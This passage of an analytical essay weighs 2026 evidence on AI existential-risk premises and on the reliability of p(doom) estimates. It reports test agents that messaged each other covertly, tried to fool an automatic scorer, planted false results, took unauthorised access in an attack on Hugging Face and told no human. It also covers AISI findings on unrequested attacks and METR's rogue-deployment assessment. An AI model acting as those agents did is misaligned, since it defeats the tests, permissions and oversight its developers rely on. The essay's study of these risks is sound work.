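The best-known evidence on capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons at both 50% and 80% reliability.

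In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times that minimum, so reaching tasks that long would require about seven more doublings. That is roughly four years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at four months, a common estimate of the recent pace.

METR gives several reasons not to rely heavily on this calculation. The tasks were all software engineering or research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out, and AI ability varies greatly between types of task. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a new set of tasks, but for only 14 of the original 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. In March it corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent results by up to 20%. METR also warns that the set of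 tasks it was using in May gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the newest models are in that range.

In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who described it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, said that those capabilities were also becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results on them didn't surprise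 him.

Developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Strategy and persuasion, two of the abilities in Carlsmith's first premise, are much harder to score. A trend in performance on software tasks therefore supports that premise less well for strategy than for programming.

The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons on real work. He writes that the horizon at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied.

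A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score so that it doesn't depend on any single set of tasks. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, gives that model a score of 167. The model was released in September, thirteen months after GPT-5, which scored 150. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024. The index therefore shows steady growth in public models. But benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to score, so the index does too, and no score on it corresponds to being able to overpower humanity.

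Companies also have models that they haven't released. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

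Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations. Naam makes little or no use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The strongest evidence for acceleration and the strongest evidence against it therefore come from different companies, and both could be accurate.

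The clearest reason not to infer real-world power from test scores comes from a biology trial. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, so the trial's primary result was null. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The trial shows that models with high scores on biology tests added little or nothing to what novices could do in the laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so we can't infer from this trial what current ones would do.

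The right grade for the capability premise is "extrapolated from a trend". AI already outperforms professionals on many software tasks. Predicting that it will outperform the best people at science, strategy and persuasion means extrapolating from progress that is faster and better measured for some of those abilities than for others. Dung's version of the premise also assumes that the AI would win a conflict with humanity. No trend measures that, so this part rests on argument alone.

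### Incentives to build agents

Five years after Carlsmith wondered whether specialised programs would make planning agents unnecessary, companies are selling such agents in large numbers. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, and some, though not all, of that money came from agents.

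The contrary evidence is McKinsey's finding that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings had stayed at 37%. If agents keep costing money without raising profits, some customers will stop paying for them. But AI developers have another incentive that doesn't depend on customers, because agents that speed up research help them get ahead of rivals.

This premise gets the top grade, "observed in the world". Carlsmith's reviewers already doubted it least, so this evidence strengthens the argument less than equally strong evidence for any other premise would.

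### Misalignment and the Hugging Face incident

The most informative case of AI misbehaviour so far took place in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. AI agents had to break into a target program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof, but some of the tasks had been made impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did next, based on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

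The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. A new internal model did most of this. Greenblatt (2026), a member of the investigating team from the safety group Redwood Research, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

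Early reports, including one in July by the technology news site The Decoder, which cited OpenAI, said that the agents were trying to steal the answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They were wrong, and could have passed by handing in the answer they had already worked out.

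METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The categories overlap:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
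| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main reason was the scorer for about 60%, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The classifications are also based on what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully explain their behaviour.

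The evidence for misalignment is clear. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks within set limits, and the agents went outside those limits to get a passing score. They often wrote that their actions were out of bounds, so they hadn't misunderstood the instructions. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking. Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* also reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says cheating becomes more common when tasks are very hard or impossible, as some were in July.

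So unintended aims are "observed in the world". But the aim here was to pass a test, and OpenAI's training had presumably rewarded passing tests. The argument for existential risk depends on aims that last across many tasks, persist when developers try to remove them, and conflict with human control. The July incident doesn't show such aims, and the support for them is still mainly the kind Hadshar found, which is argument and demonstrations in simple settings.

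### Seeking power or pursuing a task badly

In July, the agents gained access to computers and accounts that nobody had given them. This was both power-seeking and cheating on a test. People who worry about AI risk because of instrumental convergence expect power-seeking to begin with an AI pursuing a task badly. The premise depends on how far the power-seeking goes and whether it stops when it no longer helps with the task.

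Several facts support the milder reading. An agent that had organised much of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. After others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, though its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, although the agents often tried to get round automatic checks. A few agents also showed restraint. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because that would have been manipulation.

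Other facts support the more worrying reading. When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined it. Some wrote that they wanted to increase the whole group's general capabilities, which is closer to gathering power than to finishing one task. At least 7% of the records METR examined contained false results that agents had planted while testing ways to mislead the scorer. None of the agents told a human what was going on, and only three to six appear to have considered it.

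The agents' attitude to their own survival is harder to interpret. Some ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to get information for the rest. Several of these agents thought they had already failed, so staying active did little for their goal, which had partly become the group's success. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will protect themselves only when that serves their goals. The agents' behavior fits this prediction, even though it looks like evidence against the idea that AI systems will preserve themselves.

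Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that words like "rogue" treat software as a person and hide more important issues. He is right that nobody should infer from the July records that the agents are malicious. The premise doesn't require malice, though, because systems that regularly take access they weren't given are dangerous whether or not they want anything. Moody's own examples also include more deception of people than METR found. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and posed as its administrator. In another, agents being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) invented human identities to manipulate people.

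AISI has since tested directly for unrequested attacks. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, and all the targets were simulated.

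This result belongs to the second grade, "shown in experiments". AISI measured the rate of completed attacks, which rose from 6.3% to 29.2%. A more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so willingness to attack may have risen much less than fivefold, or not at all. A model that does more unrequested damage because it is more capable still fits the worriers' argument, but the test doesn't show that the model wanted lasting control of anything.

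The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is similar evidence. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI decided not to release the model in October 2026 as planned because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. A power-seeking system would exceed its permissions, but so would an overeager assistant that deletes the wrong files.

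Hadshar's statement that there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking is therefore out of date. Agents have taken access and resources that nobody offered them, for purposes nobody intended, at the expense of a real company. Limited power-seeking now counts as "observed in the world". Power-seeking that continues for its own sake, or aims at lasting control over people, remains "supported by argument alone". The most important missing evidence for this stronger claim is whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which METR's investigation didn't cover.

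### Findings that favour the sceptics

Incidents get more news coverage than uneventful months, so a fair assessment has to look for evidence that little is wrong. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and rated the risk from misalignment in the model as low. Millions of people use models like this, and nothing resembling a takeover attempt has followed.

Developers have an interest in rating the risk from their own models as low, so outside reviews matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the misalignment section of an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report. They worked only from Anthropic's own text, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was written by a second team with much more access. That team agreed that catastrophic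 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The two findings are compatible. A model can pose little risk because its aims are good, because it is too weak to do much harm, or because people are watching it closely. Only the first reason is evidence against the misalignment premise. The weakness will disappear if capability keeps growing, and nobody yet knows how well close monitoring will keep working. A low risk rating is therefore good evidence about the risk from models in 2026, but much weaker evidence about the more capable systems the argument concerns.

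The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also reassuring in part. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and gave up a planned release because of it. This was a competent response, contrary to Soares's expectation that developers would handle warnings incompetently. But it didn't delay the company's products for long, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*.

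Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest account of why such findings might continue. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. The last two are slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings to suit the motors. If AI follows the same course, society will have decades to notice problems and adapt.

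Their second argument is that ability is different from power. An AI may be very good at many things and still control nothing, because people decide what it may do. They expect people to keep control with methods that don't require perfectly aligned systems, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns. In their view, the usual catastrophe story assumes that somebody will give a system control over something vital before it has proved reliable in less important work. Businesses seldom do this, and regulators often forbid it.

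Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this account well. Many large firms haven't seen any effect of AI on their earnings, METR's staff found no use for the models' test designs, and Naam's figures suggest that real work is harder than benchmarks. The evidence fits less well in two places. AI developers adopt their own agents almost at once, so the slow spread of AI through the economy gives little protection against what happens inside their laboratories. And at Hugging Face, nobody had given the agents control over anything important, but they took access that the people in charge hadn't meant them to have.

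The sceptics' premises deserve grades too. People have often been slow to adopt powerful technologies, and this premise is graded "observed in the world". The premise that they will also be slow to adopt AI is "extrapolated from a trend", and the trend is mixed. Sceptics also claim that audits, monitoring and limited permissions will keep working on systems much more capable than today's. People have tested these methods only on weaker systems, so both this claim and the worriers' claim that the methods will stop working rely on argument.

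### Disempowerment and permanence

A permanent loss of human control would come too late to inform estimates of its likelihood, so the evidence has to come from smaller things that can be observed beforehand: whether an AI can keep running after its operators try to stop it, how quickly people notice a problem, whether their repairs last, and how often organisations hand over decisions that they can't take back.

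There is some evidence on the first of these. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust (hard for people to find and stop). It expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

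METR has published only one assessment of this kind, so that forecast doesn't yet show a trend. The companies could also leave the project without explanation any time before they approved the release of their information, and METR says that wanting to keep good relations with them affected some of its judgements. Some of its evidence may therefore have been stronger or weaker than the published version suggests.

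The July incident provides evidence on noticing and repairing problems. The agents' activity caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July, which led to a security investigation the next day. OpenAI replaced the affected system and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the following evening, agents in the new tests were exchanging messages again. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. By then, most of the leading agents had stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

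People did regain control, as they have in every incident so far, and the damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. But the first fix held for about a day, and OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A sceptic can fairly argue that the outcome is what counts, and someone more worried can reply that people took days to stop agents that were only trying to pass a test.

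None of this comes close to showing that an AI could take power from humanity. RAND's team found no conclusive way for an AI to kill everyone, and nobody has published a comparable study of permanent control. Disempowerment is therefore "supported by argument alone". Dung's argument from machines' speed and numbers may be sound, but the July agents are weak evidence for it because they had both advantages and still didn't achieve their goals.

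The premise that a loss of control would be permanent has the least evidence, and it can never have much unless the loss ends in extinction, which is plainly permanent. If machines ruled for a century, we would know only that their rule had lasted that long. The closest evidence available beforehand is whether people recover from partial losses of control. So far they always have, but those cases involved weak systems, and people who worry about AI risk argue that a stronger system would prevent recovery.

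The table lists the chain's premises in the form the argument needs.

| Premise | Grade in late 2026 | Observation that would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms the best people at science, strategy and persuasion | Extrapolated from a trend | Up: agents finish projects of several months in ordinary workplaces without help. Down: horizons on real work stay level for years |
| Developers have strong incentives to build agents that plan | Observed in the world | Down: large customers give agents up, or simpler programs replace them |
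| AI systems have aims that nobody intended | Observed for aims within a task; argument and simple demonstrations for lasting aims | Up: the same unwanted aim appears across unrelated tasks and survives retraining |
| Such systems seek power over people | Observed in a limited form; argument alone for lasting control | Up: agents keep or extend their access after it has stopped helping with the task. Down: more capable agents facing impossible tasks stop and tell somebody |
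| People fail to correct them in time | Argument alone; people have regained control in every incident so far | Up: a group of agents survives a determined effort to remove it. Down: repeated assessments find rogue deployments getting easier to stop as models improve |
| The systems disempower humanity | Argument alone | Up: a government or large company loses control of vital systems to an AI and can't get it back for months |
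| The loss is permanent | Argument alone, except for extinction | Nothing before the event could raise it much; recoveries from serious losses of control would weaken the argument |

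## Judging how far the resulting number can be trusted

The last three premises of the chain rest on argument alone, yet a forecaster has to give each an exact probability before she can multiply them. An estimate of 40% doesn't show that she might have written 20% or 70% on another day. Carlsmith's total varied between 1% and 10%. One remedy is to carry this uncertainty through the calculation.

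### Ranges in place of single figures

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where all the aliens were, since a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain other civilisations. Astronomers estimate how many there are with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets where life begins. The paper attributes the paradox to the habit of entering a single best guess for each factor.

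Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the middle values, 0.1 each, gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average was still 100 civilisations, but a few very crowded galaxies accounted for most of it.

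They then did this with the Drake equation, picking one published estimate at random for each factor. The mean was 53 million civilisations in our galaxy and the median was 100, with a 30% chance of fewer than one. When they used their own ranges, which treat the chance of life starting as uncertain by about 200 powers of ten, the mean was 27 million and the median was 0.32. The chance of fewer than one rose to 52%, so it is not very surprising that we have seen no sign of other civilisations.

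In 2022 a health economist who posts online as Froolow applied the same method to Carlsmith's premises in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that somebody builds artificial general intelligence and set no deadline. The lowest average answer was 57%, for a misbehaving system going on to disempower humanity permanently, and the highest was 97%, for strong incentives to build and use such systems. The six averages multiply to 18.7%. The product was 29.6% for the self-described experts, mostly because they were more pessimistic about stopping a system that had begun to gain power.

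Froolow then simulated 5,000 forecasters, taking each one's answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent. About half had a total risk below 3%, and about 5% had a total of 50% or more. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, an average that very low values pull down sharply. In two variations, one using only the experts' answers and the other using adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the totals were below 3%.

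The totals cluster at the low end because a single low answer makes the product low, however high the other answers are. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The simulation supports only the weaker claim that a forecaster assembled at random from these 42 people's answers would probably put the risk below 3%. Froolow concedes that the result is only as good as the survey.

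### A worked example with two premises

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if two premises are true. Each premise has a probability of either 90% or 10%, with both values equally likely, depending on facts nobody knows yet. The average probability for each premise is 50%, so the single-figure method gives 50% × 50%, or 25%.

With ranges, the total risk can be 81% (both premises high), 9% (one high and one low) or 1% (both low). How often each total comes up depends on how the premises are related:

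| Relation between the premises | Risk is 81% | Risk is 9% | Risk is 1% | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% of cases | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| High or low together | 50% | never | 50% | 41% |
| One high whenever the other is low | never | always | never | 9% |

If the premises are independent, using ranges instead of single figures gives a median risk of 9% but leaves the mean unchanged at 25%.

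The mean rises to 41% if the same unknown fact pushes both premises up or down. This seems more likely for AI, since machines that turn out to be good at hiding their aims, for instance, will be both harder to make safe and harder to stop. The chain rule gives the same result. If the first premise comes true, there is a 90% chance that its probability was one of the high ones, which raises the probability of the second premise to 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41%. A forecaster who properly assumes the earlier premises when estimating each later one has therefore already allowed for the connection. Froolow admits that the sampling method is "incredibly brittle" when premises are correlated.

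Froolow's results also conflict with the rule about independent premises. If each premise is sampled independently, the mean result should be close to 18.7%, the product of the premises' averages. But readers found a mean of 9.65% in the results, and that gap is too large to be due to chance in 5,000 runs. Either the sampling or the table of averages must differ from the essay's description, so the 9.65% also calls for some caution.

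### The mean is the figure for decisions

The gap between 1.6% and 9.65% mattered to Froolow because *Dissolving AI Risk* was an entry in a contest that offered prizes for changing a funder's probabilities. A commenter named Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the judging, argued that the higher figure was the right one to bet on.

One of his examples is a button that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you have no idea which. The mean is 25%, at which pressing the button gains you $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds, which Froolow uses, gives about 9%. At 9% pressing looks like a bad bet, so someone who relied on that figure would turn down a button that makes money on average.

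Froolow replied that both averages only summarize the full distribution and that neither is right in principle. For a bet, though, Ross is correct, because the probability of a single event, with all the uncertainty about it taken into account, is the mean. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe should use the mean, so the "dissolving" in the essay's title overstates the result. Fermi's puzzle was about how often a galaxy would be empty, which depends on the whole distribution, but the question about AI is how likely one event is, and spreading out the inputs doesn't make that event less likely.

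The distribution matters when people can learn more before they act. If the risk is either 81% or 1%, research that showed which would be very valuable, because an 81% risk would justify giving up much of AI's economic benefit and a 1% risk might not. Froolow recommended spending more on this kind of research and preparing a separate strategy for each case.

Ross warned that any 10% risk can be rewritten equally well as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as a 10% chance of near-certain disaster and a 90% chance of almost none. Such a split helps with planning only if it reflects a real fact, such as how hard alignment is, that people could discover and that their plans don't determine.

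### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ranges allow for doubt about the inputs but still take the list of premises for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability people actually want is

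P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks solid, so you put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is such a flaw at one in a thousand. The chance that the report is seriously flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so if the catastrophe did happen, the report was most likely wrong.

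One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all got the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

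Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable. A number that small measures how safe the collider is if the physics is right, but gives almost no information about the chance that the physics is wrong.

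For AI, the formula mostly changes very low and very high estimates. Thorstad's estimate was about one in five million. If there is a 95% chance that his reasoning is correct, and the risk is Carlsmith's 5% if it isn't, the total is 0.25%, more than 12,000 times his figure. The formula also lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues note, because nearly any alternative to them is lower. Someone who puts the risk at 99%, but allows a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 20%, should say 91%.

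The possibility of a flawed argument hardly changes a mid-range estimate when the argument is as solid as a good physics paper, but nobody would claim that for Carlsmith's six premises, which give a risk of about 5%. If there is an even chance that they are badly mistaken, the overall risk is the average of 5% and whatever the risk would be in that case. That average is 3% if the second figure is 1%, and 17.5% if it is 30%. Ord and colleagues suggest looking for a second, independent argument, since two are less likely to both fail than either is to fail alone. This works for colliders, where physicists can approach the same question in different ways, but most arguments about AI risk share premises.

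### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should give these numbers no weight. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024. They reissued it in October 2026 with a new preface because p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever and, in their view, the estimates had become no more rigorous. In the preface, they also clarify that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that they think numerical forecasts are good in general. Narayanan even advises a panel that makes forecasts about AI.

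They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

A forecaster could support the number by pointing to similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates your chance of a car accident from the records of drivers like you, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

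A forecaster could use a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. AI forecasters have no tested theory like this. The closest they have is a comparison between the computing power of AI systems and that of the brain, which doesn't bear on loss of control even if it is sound.

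A forecaster could also ask for trust because her earlier forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. If both forecast events of every likelihood, G's mistakes affect so few forecasts, and worsen G's score so little each time, that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that F is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. A superforecaster could therefore have an excellent record on elections and still wildly overestimate the probability of rare disasters.

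The point about mixed records is strong, but it depends on the mixture. Suppose G forecasts only rare events, and gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If G were right, at least one of them would have a 95% chance of happening. When none happens, G's 1% figure looks too high. So people can detect this kind of exaggeration if they have a few hundred rare events of the right kind and can wait for the results. They don't yet have such a list for AI disasters.

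Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a cautious forecaster has reason to choose the higher end of their range. These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show how large the bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think that people who want restrictions have to justify their figures to the public.

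### Replies to the case

One answer is that risk managers never have the probabilities they would like. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers, like people estimating AI risk, had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested estimates from experts. It is right that they have to choose, but the comparison is less convincing as a defence of the AI estimates, because the engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights and knew which part might fail.

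Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the original essay within weeks. Her *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) argues that putting probabilities on such events is useful, including for policy. An attached summary adds that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can usefully forecast AI progress, but they deny that skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to predicting extinction. A record of predictions about AI progress doesn't settle whether that skill carries over.

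Alexander had criticized related reasoning a year earlier, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The "safe uncertainty fallacy" is the inference from "we have literally no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the future of AI was radically uncertain. Alexander recalled that people used to reason this way about when powerful AI would arrive, and he pointed out that things sometimes arrive soon even when nobody has any idea when they will come.

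Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy in its plain form, since they never say that AI will be fine. They also largely agree with Alexander that giving a probability to a unique event is legitimate in principle. But they say that governments should refuse to restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader of the 2024 essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is fair, because "probably increases the risk" is itself a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, and it too lacks a reference class or tested theory to support it. The policies they recommend elsewhere in the essay would be easier to defend, because those are meant to help whether the risk is large or negligible.

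Another reader noticed that p(doom) combines how dangerous AI is with how people are expected to respond to it. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it, and governments can then decide whether deflection is worth paying for. AI has no similar baseline, because developers make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building a product. A p(doom) of 2% could come from someone who thinks AI is fairly safe or from someone who thinks it is deadly but expects governments to ban it in time. Using the second person's 2% as a reason not to regulate would be a bad mistake, because that estimate assumes a ban.

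### Answers from experts, superforecasters and language models

Researchers have nonetheless collected many such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor call the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. According to Open Philanthropy, the Forecasting Research Institute held it between June and October 2022. AI experts, superforecasters and others made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds, and the organisers paid those who succeeded. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

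The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, for example that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

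Surveys of AI researchers have more participants but require less work from each. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Hanania reports that in a December 2024 survey the median was 10%, with a quarter of researchers saying 1% or less and a quarter saying 25% or more. The higher median may mean that researchers had grown more worried, or that different people chose to reply. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a concern about who replies to surveys in this series, since researchers who care about the question may be more likely to answer it.

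In September 2026, the economist and columnist Tim Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI forecasters to estimate the chances of disasters caused by AI. These disasters range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The estimates for that last outcome were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, is part of the project.

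In November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk published *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, for which he put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at every reasoning setting each model offered. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. 88% of answers listed loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Estimates rose with the model's price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, but longer reasoning hardly changed them.

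| Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half: near 0% to 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% | Middle half: 1% to 25% |
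| Language models, 2026 | Same as the 2023 survey | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |

AIRO's figures don't fit in the table because Harford gives them only as upper limits and they cover a disaster that most of humanity would survive. The other rows aren't fully comparable either, because the tournament's figures cover only extinction, while the surveys' figures include disempowerment. The superforecasters' direct estimate for Carlsmith's route, 1% by 2070, also includes disempowerment.

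### What agreement and disagreement show

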